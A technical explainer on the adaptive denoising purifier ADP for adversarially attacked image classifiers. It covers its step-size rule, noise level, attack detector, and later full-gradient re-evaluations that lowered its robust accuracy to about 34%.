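In the two-point example, with clean values of +1 and −1 and σ = 0.5, the best estimate for an observed value of 0.2 is tanh(0.8), or 0.66, a compromise between the two points. Applying the same formula to 0.66 gives 0.99. Repeated steps settle on one of the two points, but not necessarily the right one.

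### Measuring the step

To find a step size, Yoon and colleagues assume that in a small region around the current image x_t the network's output has a simple form:

s(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/σ_t

This describes a Gaussian cloud of noisy images with centre μ and standard deviation σ_t. Neither μ nor σ_t is known in advance.

The score of a Gaussian is −(x − μ)/σ_t², but the formula correctly divides by σ_t rather than σ_t² because s(x) approximates σ_t times the score. Yoon and colleagues loosely call both quantities the score, which can make the equation look like a mistake.

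They want each update to shorten the output by a fixed fraction λ, since the output should fall to zero as the image approaches μ. Inserting the update x_{t+1} = x_t + α s(x_t) into the local formula gives

s(x_{t+1}) ≈ −(x_t + α s(x_t) − μ)/σ_t = (1 − α/σ_t) s(x_t)

For this to equal (1 − λ) s(x_t), the step size has to be

α = λσ_t

The remaining task is to estimate σ_t. ADP moves the image a tiny distance along the output, to x′ = x_t + δ s(x_t), and runs the network again. By the same calculation,

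s(x′) ≈ (1 − δ/σ_t) s(x_t)

so the output should shrink by the fraction δ/σ_t. ADP measures the shrinkage by comparing the new output with the old one along the old direction:

r = s(x′) · s(x_t) / ‖s(x_t)‖²

Setting r equal to 1 − δ/σ_t and solving gives σ_t = δ/(1 − r). The step size is then

α = λδ / (1 − r)

Yoon and colleagues used λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001 in all their experiments with this rule and found that λ needed little tuning. The probe changes a typical value by about δ, which is roughly 1/400 of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

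With such a small probe, the two outputs are almost identical. For σ_t = 0.25, the ratio r is 0.99996, and the step size depends entirely on the 0.00004 difference between r and 1. Since 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, they can represent this difference, but rounding errors inside a large network could still make the estimate noisy.

The final formula does not contain σ_t. It depends only on how quickly the network's output shrinks as the image moves, so it would work equally well for a network that returned the true score. That output would shrink by δ/σ_t² for a probe of the same form, and the formula would give a step of λσ_t², which moves the image exactly as far as before. Predicting the step size therefore requires knowing whether to divide by σ_t or σ_t², but running ADP does not.

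### From σ = 0.25 to a clean image

If the local formula holds and the network recovers the injected noise level, the first estimate is σ_t = 0.25 and the first step size is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A typical entry, where the network's output is about 1 in size, changes by about three brightness levels out of 255. The update removes 5% of the noise and leaves a noise level of 0.2375, so the next step size is 0.0119.

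After n such updates, the remaining noise is

0.25 × 0.95ⁿ

Ten updates leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the starting noise, for a noise level of 0.15. It would take 63 updates to reach 0.01, roughly the level at which noise becomes hard to see.

With these numbers, ADP would be a poor purifier. Under the local formula, the attack shrinks like any other displacement from μ, so about 60% of it would also remain after ten updates. And the classifier, which Yoon and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs, would have to label images with a lot of visible noise.

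Results on CIFAR-10-C suggest that the classifier would do badly on images with noise of strength 0.15 left in them. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each. The undefended classifier labelled only 32.94% of the images with Gaussian noise correctly. With ADP at σ = 0.25, it labelled 86.14% of the ordinary test images correctly. The comparison is rough because the noise in CIFAR-10-C doesn't have a single strength that matches 0.15, but it seems unlikely that the classifier could do so well if ten updates removed only 40% of the noise.

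### Why real steps may be longer

A likely explanation is that the network's output shrinks less than the local formula predicts. This is an inference from the network's design, because Yoon and colleagues don't report the step sizes that their rule produced.

The local formula holds σ_t fixed while the image moves. That would be right for a network that takes the noise level as an input, as the original NCSN did. But NCSNv2 has to infer the level from the image, which becomes less noisy as it moves along s(x), so the inferred level falls.

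An extreme case makes the consequence clear. Suppose that there is only one clean image, μ. A noisy copy lies at a distance of about √3072 σ from it, so an ideal network can calculate the noise level from the distance:

σ̂(x) = ‖x − μ‖ / √3072

Its output is −(x − μ)/σ̂(x), which always has length √3072, or about 55. When the image moves 1% closer to μ, the numerator and σ̂ both fall by 1%, so the output stays the same. The ratio r is then exactly 1, so the formula for the step size divides by zero.

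Roughly the same happens with real photographs. Training teaches the network to return −z at every noise level, where z is the unit-variance noise. If the noisy image is x + σz and the network returns −z, the probe moves the image to x + (σ − δ)z. This is the same photograph with a slightly weaker version of the same noise, so the training target is still −z.

A real network's output does change a little. As the noise gets weaker, more of it is hard to tell from fine texture, so the output gets shorter. The network also recovers more detail, which shifts its estimate of the clean image and slightly changes the output's direction. These changes, along with errors in the network's estimate of the noise level, bring r below 1, but probably by less than δ/σ. If so, ADP overestimates σ_t and takes a step longer than 5% of the noise level.

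A longer step also removes more noise. An update of size α turns x + σz into x + (σ − α)z as long as the network's output stays close to −z. The table shows the results of starting at σ = 0.25 if the output shrinks by some fixed fraction of the amount the local formula predicts.

| Shrinkage, as a share of the prediction | First estimate of σ_t | First step size | Noise left after ten updates | Updates needed to reach 0.01 |
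|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.150 | 63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 31 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.014 | 12 |
| 10% | 2.50 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | 5 |

The real share probably varies by step and by image. But if it were around 20%, ten updates would be just about enough, which fits the accuracy Yoon and colleagues measured much better than a share of 100% does.

The share can also be too small. At 5%, the step equals the noise level, and the first update moves the image all the way to the conditional mean. Below 2.5%, the step is more than twice the noise level, and the update overshoots so far that the image ends up farther from the photograph than it started. A purifier that relies on a very small difference between r and 1 could occasionally overshoot this far, and neither the pseudocode nor the description of ADP caps α.

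### Other step rules

The adaptive rule did not work well without injected noise (σ = 0), so Yoon and colleagues had to tune the step sizes for those experiments by hand on validation images.

Steps that are too short could explain the failure. An attacked image without added noise differs from the original photograph by at most 0.031 per value. Even if the rule estimated σ_t as 0.031, the first step would be only 0.0016. Ten updates would leave 60% of the perturbation, or about 5/255, which is more than enough to fool an undefended classifier. The network might also detect almost no noise in the image, which would make the steps even shorter.

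The local formula is doubtful here as well. Attacked images usually gave longer outputs than natural ones, and Yoon and colleagues used a length threshold of 25 to tell them apart. The output lengths for both kinds of image can therefore be far from the length of about 55 that the network learned to return for Gaussian noise, so there is little reason to expect the output to shrink as it would for a Gaussian cloud.

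Tuning by hand usually meant searching for one constant step size, because searching for a separate value for every update would have taken too long. A constant step removes a small share of heavy noise and a large share of faint noise. If it is small enough for the last update, it makes slow progress at the start. A larger constant step brings the image close to the photograph quickly but then jumps back and forth across it. The adaptive rule avoids this problem by shrinking the step along with the estimated noise.

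A falling schedule does the same without any measurement. Yoon and colleagues used one on CIFAR-10-C for a purifier trained with AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered versions of an image. Its ten step sizes fell exponentially from 0.08 to 0.0008, so each was about 60% of the one before. They add up to about 0.20, which is twice the total of ten adaptive steps from σ = 0.25 if the local formula holds. The first step alone makes up 40% of the schedule's total.

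The starting value suits this network. Yoon and colleagues trained it on noise no weaker than 0.085, ten times the usual minimum, because AugMix changes photographs so much that fainter noise would give the alterations too much weight. A first step of 0.08 is thus nearly a full step to the conditional mean at the lowest noise level used in training. They tested this schedule on blur, fog and other common corruptions, so the results don't measure how well it would remove an attack.

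ADP's step size of λσ_t is equivalent to the one in Song and Ermon's NCSN sampler, which is proportional to σ². The sampler multiplies its step size by the score, while ADP multiplies its step size by s(x), which is σ times the score. A step of ησ² along the score, where η is a constant, is therefore the same movement as a step of ησ along s(x). In both methods, the step size along s(x) is a fixed fraction of the noise level.

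The main difference is that the sampler follows a fixed list of noise levels and ADP does not. The list gives the approximate noise level the sampler's image should have at each step, and the sampler takes about 430 updates to go from 0.25 to 0.01. ADP must cover a similar range in about ten updates. Later purifiers based on a reverse SDE went back to a fixed schedule.

### When the updates stop

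Yoon and colleagues give two rules for stopping before step T. In their description, the updates stop when the step size α falls below a threshold τ. In the pseudocode, the updates stop when the length of the output, ‖s(x_t)‖, falls below τ. The threshold is 0.001 in both, but the rules behave very differently.

A step size below 0.001 means an estimated noise level below 0.02. In the worked numbers above, the noise level falls from σ = 0.25 to below 0.02 after 50 updates. If the real steps are half the noise level, as in the last row of the table, this takes seven updates, so the stopping rule could well end a run early.

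The stopping rule in the pseudocode almost certainly never ends the run early. It requires the length of the score network's output to fall below 0.001, but that length starts at about 55, and even if every update shortened it by 5%, this would take more than 200 updates. In practice, anyone who implements the pseudocode literally will run all T updates. They will also have to correct an index, because the printed line for the step size uses the output at x_t before the algorithm has computed x_t. It should use x_{t−1}, as in the derivation.

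Yoon and colleagues don't state the value of T for their main experiments, and later papers report different values. Croce and colleagues give T = 10, while Lee and Kim, who describe ADP as a deterministic version of Langevin dynamics, write that it uses up to eight steps. Early stopping might account for the "up to", but neither paper explains its number. The difference is small under the local formula, which leaves 66% of the noise after eight updates and 60% after ten. It could matter more with longer steps. If each step is a quarter of the noise level, eight updates leave 0.025 and ten leave 0.014.

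### What the cleaning costs

Each update needs two passes through the score network, one for the direction and one for the probe. Croce and colleagues count 200 of these passes per image, from ten updates on each of ten copies, plus ten passes through the classifier. The score network has 29.7 million parameters, slightly fewer than the classifier. In their tests, classification took 176 times as long with ADP as with the classifier alone.

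This made ADP the third slowest of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined, which took from 2 to 518 times as long as the classifier alone. They caution that such measurements depend on the hardware and the implementation, but question whether defences this slow are practical, however robust they are.

Yoon and colleagues say ADP needs several orders of magnitude fewer steps than earlier purifiers. ADP updates each copy ten times, compared with 1,500 times in Hill and colleagues' method, a reduction of about two orders of magnitude. The saving in computation is smaller because ADP cleans ten copies and runs the network twice per update, for a total of 200 forward passes. One long chain in Hill and colleagues' method takes 1,500 forward and 1,500 backward passes, or about 15 times as many passes in total.

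The ten copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor with enough memory can clean them at the same time. The 20 passes for each copy must run one after another, because each update starts from the result of the last. Half of these passes serve only to measure the step size, so a fixed schedule with the same number of updates would need half as many passes through the score network.

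## How much noise should be added first?

ADP first adds noise to the image, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Yoon and colleagues give two reasons for this step. The noise is much larger than the attack, so it should "screen out" the perturbation, and it makes the input resemble the score network's training images. But the noise also hides real detail, so a higher σ lowers accuracy on clean images.

### What the noise is for

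Before clipping, noise with σ = 0.25 has a Euclidean length of about √3072 × 0.25, or 13.9, which is eight times the length of the largest allowed perturbation (1.74).

The attack also barely changes the strength of the noise that the network sees. With both present, the typical disturbance per value is

√(0.25² + 0.031²) ≈ 0.252

which is less than 1% above 0.25. Neighbouring noise levels in the network's training are about 4% apart, so in this respect an attacked image with added noise is an ordinary input.

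Yoon and colleagues added noise because the deterministic purifier failed against SPSA, an attack that needs no access to the gradient. SPSA feeds slightly altered copies of an image through the whole system and estimates the gradient from the differences in loss. With 1,280 copies per estimate, it reduced accuracy to 47.6% without added noise, but only to 80.80% with noise of σ = 0.25.

Yoon and colleagues write that noise generally improves robust accuracy, but in their table it does so only under SPSA. Under BPDA, accuracy was 76.87% without noise and 70.01% with it, with the attacker averaging over noise draws in the noisy case. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so it makes more sense to compare the lowest figure for each version. These are 47.6% without noise and 67.60% with it, which favours adding noise. SPSA may be a poor test of the noisy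 version, since fresh noise in every query makes small differences in loss hard to measure.

### Noise averages out and the perturbation does not

Comparing lengths makes the noise look more effective than it is. The noise typically moves the image only 0.25 along the attack's direction, while the attack moves it about seven times as far. Someone who knew the perturbation could tell whether a noisy image contained it with only about one error in 4,000 tries. To hide the attack within one standard deviation, σ would have to be 1.74, more than the entire range from black to white.

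So the noise doesn't erase the perturbation, and the purifier still has to remove it. A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that along some direction clean images follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation a. For a noisy value y, the best estimate of the clean value is then

E[x | y] = k y, where k = a² / (a² + σ²)

Now let y = x + δ + ε, where δ is the perturbation along this direction and ε is the added noise. Averaged over many draws of ε, the estimate is k(x + δ). Averaging removes the noise but leaves a fixed fraction k of the perturbation, however many draws are used.

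Fine detail varies little between photographs. If a is 0.1, the denoiser keeps 80% of the perturbation at σ = 0.05, 50% at σ = 0.10 and 14% at σ = 0.25. Coarse features, such as the brightness of large areas, vary much more. If a is 1, 94% of the perturbation remains even at σ = 0.25. Strong noise therefore helps much more against attacks on fine detail than against attacks on coarse features. The denoiser also shrinks the genuine detail x by the same factor k as the attack, which is why clean accuracy falls.

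An attacker can exploit what remains by averaging over noise draws with EOT. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* justifies this with the identity

∇ E[L(x + ε)] = E[∇L(x + ε)]

where L is the loss of the whole system. The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. The random error in the estimate falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws.

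Yoon and colleagues varied the number of draws per step in a BPDA attack on ADP at σ = 0.25. Accuracy was 76.46% with one draw, 72.90% with five, 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50. Their main results use 15 draws. Since accuracy was still falling at 50, those results slightly overstate robustness even against BPDA.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the "washing out" argument more directly. It studied diffusion purifiers, which add noise up to a chosen level and then remove it with a diffusion model, a close relative of the score network. Like ADP, one of these purifiers adds noise only at the start and then makes deterministic updates. Another adds noise at the start and again at every update.

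In one experiment, the attacker was given the exact noise values that the purifier would use. The purifier that added noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness. The one that added fresh noise kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew every draw. The noise was just as strong when the attacker knew it, so these losses suggest that noise does not protect the classifier by drowning out the perturbation.

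Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers remove perturbations only weakly, and resist attacks mainly because randomness keeps the attacker from finding the most effective attack direction. Even a perfectly estimated average gradient can point away from the best direction for any particular random draw. When the researchers added more randomness to the denoising process, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell slightly.

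An attacker can't normally know the noise in advance, unless the random seed leaks, so the experiment shows where the robustness comes from but doesn't measure how robust the defense is against a real attacker. Liu and colleagues did not test ADP, but it also adds noise only at the start, so their explanation probably applies to it.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) also argue that defences based on randomly transforming the input are flawed. Random changes interfere with an attack only if they affect the classifier's output. A purifier that removes the noise makes the output stable again, which makes the classifier easier to attack. Gao does acknowledge in conference slides that randomness makes black-box attacks harder, which fits ADP's much higher accuracy under SPSA.

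Averaging over several purified copies has a similar effect. In *Stochastic Security* (2020), Hill, Mitchell and Zhu point out that a classifier averaged over all possible random draws is deterministic. A finite number of copies only approximates this average, so an image may appear to fool the system because of an unlucky draw. They found that 150 copies gave stable enough results to judge attacks on their own purifier, whereas ADP uses ten.

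Unlucky draws are also a security problem. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns that randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. If an image fools a system on 5% of draws, submitting it 14 times gives the attacker a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where 0.25 comes from

Yoon and colleagues took their noise level from a rule of thumb for kernel methods, which compare data points by their distance:

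σ = median ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / √D

The median is over pairs of images, and D is the number of values per image. For CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.25 corresponds to a median distance of about 13.9, so the noise moves each image by about the typical distance between two images.

The noise almost never points towards a different photograph, so it doesn't make the image look like one. The noisy image is 13.9 away from the original, and about √2 × 13.9, or 19.6, away from a photograph that was at the median distance before the noise was added. The noise mainly makes it harder to tell apart images that differ in small details.

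The formula doesn't depend on the attack, the classifier or the labels, so σ would stay the same even if the attacker's perturbation limit doubled. The rule also gives 0.25 for CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes instead of ten. On CIFAR-100, ADP reduced clean accuracy from 79.86% to 60.66%, a loss of 19 percentage points, compared with ten on CIFAR-10. Telling 100 classes apart probably takes finer detail, which the noise is more likely to hide.

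### Noise levels from 0.05 to 0.40

Yoon and colleagues also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at eight noise levels. The purifier-blind attack is PGD on the classifier alone.

| σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under BPDA with EOT (%) | Accuracy under purifier-blind PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35 | 6.08 | 66.94 |
| 0.10 | 93.09 | 41.06 | 87.13 |
| 0.15 | 90.36 | 57.73 | 86.34 |
| 0.20 | 86.80 | 67.36 | 85.74 |
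| 0.25 | 86.14 | 70.01 | 83.93 |
| 0.30 | 80.98 | 69.06 | 78.89 |
| 0.35 | 79.44 | 69.70 | 77.54 |
| 0.40 | 77.41 | 69.67 | 75.80 |

These robust accuracies predate full-gradient tests of ADP, so they show how the noise level affects robustness to weaker attacks. The purifier-blind figures also differ from the paper's main results, 85.45% at σ = 0.10 and 80.24% at σ = 0.25, and Yoon and colleagues don't explain why.

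The best noise level against the purifier-blind attack is σ = 0.10. This attacker fits the perturbation closely to the undefended classifier without checking whether it survives purification, so moderate noise and a few updates are enough to disrupt it. More noise only removes detail from the image. From σ = 0.10 upwards, accuracy under this attack falls along with clean accuracy and stays within six points of it.

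BPDA with EOT uses gradients from purified copies, so it favours perturbations that still work after cleaning. At σ = 0.10, too much of the perturbation remains, and accuracy is 41.06%. It rises to 70.01% at σ = 0.25 and then stays within one point of that. The median rule gives σ = 0.25, which has the highest accuracy in this column, but the sweep gives little reason to prefer it to 0.40 except clean accuracy, which is almost nine points higher.

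The best level also depends on how often attacks happen. Going from σ = 0.10 to 0.25 costs 6.95 points on clean images and gains 28.95 points on images attacked by BPDA with EOT. If a is now the share of attacked images, the change pays off when

28.95 a > 6.95 (1 − a)

that is, when attackers have altered more than about 19% of the incoming images. If the attackers don't know about the purifier, σ = 0.10 is better for any share.

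Part of the gain from stronger noise may come from a weakness in the attack. With stronger noise, the purifier has to reconstruct more of the image, which makes BPDA's identity approximation less accurate. Measured robust accuracy could therefore rise with σ even if the purifier removed no more of the perturbation, and the best noise level might differ under a full-gradient attack.

The version without noise scored 76.87% under BPDA, which is surprising because the sweep's score at σ = 0.05 was only 6.08%. But the noiseless version also used hand-tuned step sizes, so noise wasn't the only difference. At σ = 0.05, the adaptive rule may have removed too little, leaving the purified images close to their inputs, and BPDA works best when the two are close.

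Adding noise can also lower accuracy on unattacked images with poor contrast. On the fog images in CIFAR-10-C, the undefended classifier scored 87.94%, ADP without noise 87.85% and ADP at σ = 0.25 only 62.99%. On the low-contrast images, the scores were 75.21%, 75.07% and 48.04%. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the noise fails to screen out these corruptions because they are larger than adversarial perturbations. But this can't explain why accuracy falls so far below that of the undefended classifier. More likely, the added noise hides the faint outlines still visible through the fog.

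Later diffusion purifiers have the same trade-off. *NADD* (2026) notes that adding strong noise and then running a good reverse process should return an image that looks like real data, but that the underlying theorem does not guarantee the image will belong to the original class.

### Less noise for images that look clean

If every image gets the same σ, clean images lose detail to noise that only attacked images need. Yoon and colleagues tried to avoid this by detecting attacks before adding noise. Their detector uses the score norm, ‖s(x)‖, which is the length of the network's output and is usually larger for attacked images.

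If the score norm is above 25, ADP treats the image as attacked and adds noise with σ = 0.25. Otherwise it adds noise with σ = 0.05. This rule raised clean accuracy from 86.14% to 95.74%, close to the undefended classifier's 95.80%. Accuracy under BPDA with EOT barely changed, from 70.01% to 69.85%, which suggests that nearly all the attacked images exceeded the threshold.

The clean accuracy of 95.74% doesn't match the sweep, though. Adding noise with σ = 0.05 to every image gave only 93.35%, and using stronger noise on some images should not raise that. The higher figure would make sense if images below the threshold skipped purification. Yoon and colleagues hint at this elsewhere in the paper, writing that detection avoids unnecessary purification of natural images.

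Attackers can also target the detector. An attacker who can keep the score norm below 25 faces a very weak defence, since accuracy under BPDA with EOT is 6.08% at σ = 0.05. If such images skip purification, they reach the undefended classifier. The attacker could minimise the score norm while maximising the classification loss, much as Carlini and Wagner added MagNet's detectors to their attack's objective.

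Yoon and colleagues had already built an attack of this kind, the joint score attack. Each step combines the classifier's gradient with the score network's output:

x ← x + α ( ½ sign s(x) + ½ sign ∇L(x) )

The first term moves the image towards higher density, where the score norm should be lower, and the second makes the classifier err. In their histograms, attacked images had larger score norms than clean images, except under joint attacks. ADP scored 70.61% against this attack without the detector. With the detector, they report robust accuracy only under BPDA with EOT, which does not optimize for a lower score norm. The 69.85% is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the threshold.

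### Sample-specific noise injection

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the threshold with a sliding scale in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Their method, SSNI, works with existing diffusion purifiers, which set the amount of noise by a step number t* on a fixed schedule. One of these, DiffPure, uses t* = 100 for CIFAR-10 images under the usual attack limit. In one example from the paper, the classifier labels a picture of a dog correctly after purification at t* = 60 but labels it a frog at t* = 100. For another image, 100 steps of noise were too few to remove the attack.

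Score norms for a batch of CIFAR-10 images rose as the attack strength increased from 0 to 8/255, so the norm might indicate how much noise an image needs as well as whether someone has attacked it.

Their score network takes the noise level as an input, unlike NCSNv2, so the norm depends on which level they choose. To reduce this dependence, they average the score over a range of low noise levels:

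EPS(x) = E[∇ log p_t(x)], with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 20

Here p_t is the density of images after t steps of noise, and EPS stands for expected perturbation score. SSNI then converts the length of this average into a noise level for the image:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp( −(‖EPS(x)‖ − μ)/τ ))

In this formula, μ is the mean EPS norm of 5,000 clean training images. The constant τ sets how gradually the noise level rises, and the bias b lets suspicious images receive more noise than t*. Sun and colleagues chose τ = 20 because robust accuracy was highest at that value.

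With t* = 100 and b = 0, an image with the average clean norm gets 50 steps of noise. An image 20 units above the average gets 73, and one 60 units above gets 95. A typical clean image still gets half the usual number of steps, whereas ADP's detector cuts σ to a fifth.

Sun and colleagues tested SSNI on DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers, GDMP and GNS. They attacked with PGD, using EOT over 20 noise draws and taking gradients through a shortened purification process. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

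| Dataset and purifier | Clean, fixed noise | Clean, SSNI | Robust, fixed noise | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71 | 93.29 | 47.98 | 48.63 |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45 | 94.08 | 36.72 | 40.95 |
| CIFAR-10, GNS | 90.10 | 93.55 | 56.05 | 56.45 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23 | 70.25 | 30.34 | 33.66 |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22 | 75.07 | 0.39 | 5.21 |
| ImageNet, GNS | 70.18 | 72.69 | 42.45 | 43.48 |

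The gain in clean accuracy is consistent, but most of the gains in robust accuracy are small. Each test used 512 images, so DiffPure's 0.65-point gain on CIFAR-10 is about three images. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.4 points under three further attacks on CIFAR-10, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

The results depend on how SSNI converts the norm into noise. Sun and colleagues also tried a linear scale, which raised clean accuracy by similar amounts but usually lowered robust accuracy, for example from 56.05% to 53.71% for GNS on CIFAR-10. Using the score at a single noise level instead of the average also lowered robust accuracy for all three purifiers. In one CIFAR-10 test, raising the bias b from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy from 55.27% to 59.18% but reduced clean accuracy from 94.34% to 92.97%.

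The experiments also show how much BPDA can overstate robustness. DiffPure with fixed noise scored 81.90% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, but 47.98% when the attacker used gradients through the purifier. ADP's noise sweep relied on BPDA and the even weaker purifier-blind attack.

SSNI is open to the same kind of attack as ADP's detector. Sun and colleagues' attack recomputes the noise level at every step, but its objective doesn't reward a lower EPS norm. An attacker could add a term that does, to try to make the purifier use less noise. SSNI's sliding scale avoids the sudden drop in protection at a threshold, but a low enough norm would still bring the noise close to zero. Sun and colleagues don't report how far an attacker can lower the norm while still fooling the classifier.

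Measuring the norm also takes time. With DiffPure on one graphics processor, SSNI increased the time per image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet. The ImageNet increase is 60%, though Sun and colleagues call the extra step lightweight.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) also varies the noise within each image. It adds more noise to the frequency bands that attacks are most likely to affect, because uniform noise isn't adjusted for how a perturbation is spread between coarse and fine patterns.

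## How robust are these purifiers when the attacker knows them?

In its developers' 2021 tests, ADP correctly classified about 70% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, more than any adversarially trained classifier in their comparison. Two other groups later attacked it using gradients taken through every purification step, and both measured about 34% accuracy.

### The 2021 tests

Yoon and colleagues put ADP in front of a WideResNet-28-10 trained on ordinary photographs. They assumed the attacker knew the purifier's exact step sizes and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The BPDA and joint attacks on the noisy version average over 15 noise draws (EOT).

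| Attack | ADP, σ = 0.25 | ADP, no added noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14 | 90.60 |
| BPDA, 40 iterations | 70.01 | 76.87 |
| BPDA, 100 iterations | 69.71 | not reported |
| Joint attack (score) | 70.61 | 80.81 |
| Joint attack (full) | 78.39 | 80.58 |
| SPSA | 80.80 | 47.6 |

The joint score attack combines the classifier's gradient with the score network's output. The "full" version replaces the score network's output with f(x) − x, the whole change that the purifier makes to the image. Both versions change a pixel value only where the two directions have the same sign. Neither uses the purifier's gradient, so the attacker does not learn how a change to the input would alter the cleaned image.

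The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 64.08%, and Hill and colleagues' energy-based purifier scored 54.90% under BPDA with EOT. But the tests were not equally hard, because an adversarially trained classifier is a single network whose true gradient PGD can follow, while the attack on ADP used only an approximation of its gradient.

Raising the number of BPDA iterations from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.30 points. This small drop could mean that the attack had found almost all of the defense's weaknesses, or that it had gone as far as it could in a poor direction. Averaging over more noise draws did help the attacker. At 50 draws, accuracy was 67.60% and still falling.

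The paper lists a full-gradient attack first among its attacks, but the results tables give no accuracy for it. For a "one-step unrolling" attack, which differentiates through a single purifier update and the classifier, the supplement reports only the score norms of the resulting images. So the published figures don't show how robust ADP is against an attacker who uses its gradient.

### A query attack that beats a gradient attack

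Without added noise, SPSA reduced accuracy to 47.6%, while BPDA, which uses gradients, reduced it only to 76.87%. An attacker with the networks' parameters should do at least as well as SPSA, which needs only the system's outputs, so BPDA's weaker result means its gradients were poor.

SPSA's own gradient is rough. It draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, runs the complete system on x + cv and x − cv for some small c, and averages the following over many draws:

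v · ( L(x + cv) − L(x − cv) ) / 2c

Here L is the loss of the purifier and classifier together. The fraction is approximately the slope of the loss along v. Multiplying this slope by v and averaging recovers the gradient, because the contributions of other pixel values to a given entry cancel on average.

The random errors cancel slowly, though. With a single pair of queries, the error in each entry is about as large as the length of the whole gradient, which is √3072, or about 55, times a typical entry. The 1,280 queries in Yoon and colleagues' test make 640 pairs, and averaging over them divides the error by about 25. The error is then still about twice a typical entry, so SPSA gets the sign of such an entry right only about two times in three. BPDA did much worse than SPSA despite this noise, which suggests that BPDA's direction had little to do with the true gradient.

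*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, checks for this symptom before it runs its main attacks. Its threshold is a gap of 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and ADP without added noise has a gap of 0.29.

With noise of σ = 0.25, BPDA is again the stronger attack, as would normally be expected, with accuracy at 70.01% under BPDA and 80.80% under SPSA. Yoon and colleagues took this to mean that the noise had fixed the weakness. But fresh noise also makes SPSA's measurements unreliable, so it may have kept SPSA from exposing the problem while leaving BPDA's gradient as poor as before.

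### Two re-evaluations with the full gradient

Croce and colleagues pointed out that attacking ADP doesn't require BPDA, because the purifier consists of forward passes through a score network, which standard software can differentiate. They ran APGD for ten steps and averaged each step's gradient over 200 noise draws. The attack reduced ADP's accuracy on 1,000 test images from 86.9% to 33.7%.

They used Song and Ermon's published score network and a standard classifier with the same architecture as Yoon and colleagues'. For simplicity, they treated ADP's adaptive step sizes as constants when computing the gradient. Differentiating through the step sizes as well did not strengthen the attack.

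Lee and Kim made a different trade between steps and draws. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 draws per step, on 512 images. They also ran BPDA and AutoAttack on the same purifier:

| Attack on ADP | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 66.91 ± 1.75 |
| AutoAttack | 59.53 ± 0.87 |
| PGD with EOT, full gradient | 33.48 ± 0.86 |

The BPDA result is close to the 69.71% that Yoon and colleagues reported, so Lee and Kim evidently reproduced the defence properly. PGD ran for twice as many iterations as BPDA, but increasing BPDA's iterations from 40 to 100 hardly mattered in the 2021 tests, so the gradient must account for most of the 33-point difference.

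The 33.7% and 33.48% figures agree so closely partly by luck. The margins in the table, like the 0.54 points that Croce and colleagues give for their own figure, measure variation between repeated runs. Choosing different test images would typically shift the result by another 1.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and two points for a sample of 512. Still, two groups using different attacks and different samples got about the same result.

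ADP's small number of steps, its main selling point, made these attacks possible. To differentiate through a chain of updates, the attacker's computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results of each one. Lee and Kim note that ADP takes few enough steps for the attacker to compute the exact gradient. Doing the same for Hill and colleagues' 1,500 updates would take far more memory or computation.

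### Why the identity misleads an attack on chained steps

Each ADP update adds α s(x_{t−1}) to the image. With α held fixed, a small change d to the image before the update becomes a change of J_t d afterwards, where

J_t = I + α ∇s(x_{t−1})

I is the identity matrix and ∇s is the matrix of derivatives of the score network's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the noisy image at the start of purification is

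J_1ᵀ J_2ᵀ … J_Tᵀ ∇L(x_T)

where x_T is the cleaned image, L is now the classifier's loss and ᵀ marks the transpose. BPDA replaces every J_t with I, which leaves only ∇L(x_T), the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image.

For one short update this is a fair approximation, because J_t is close to I. But a purifier shrinks some patterns much more than others, and these differences compound with each update. If each update keeps 80% of a fine-grained pattern in the perturbation and 99% of a coarse one, then after ten updates 11% of the fine pattern remains and 90% of the coarse one.

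If the classifier is three times as sensitive to the fine pattern as to the coarse one, BPDA directs the attack at the fine pattern. But the sensitivity of the whole system is about 0.3 (3 × 0.11) for the fine pattern and 0.90 for the coarse one, so the attacker should concentrate on the coarse pattern.

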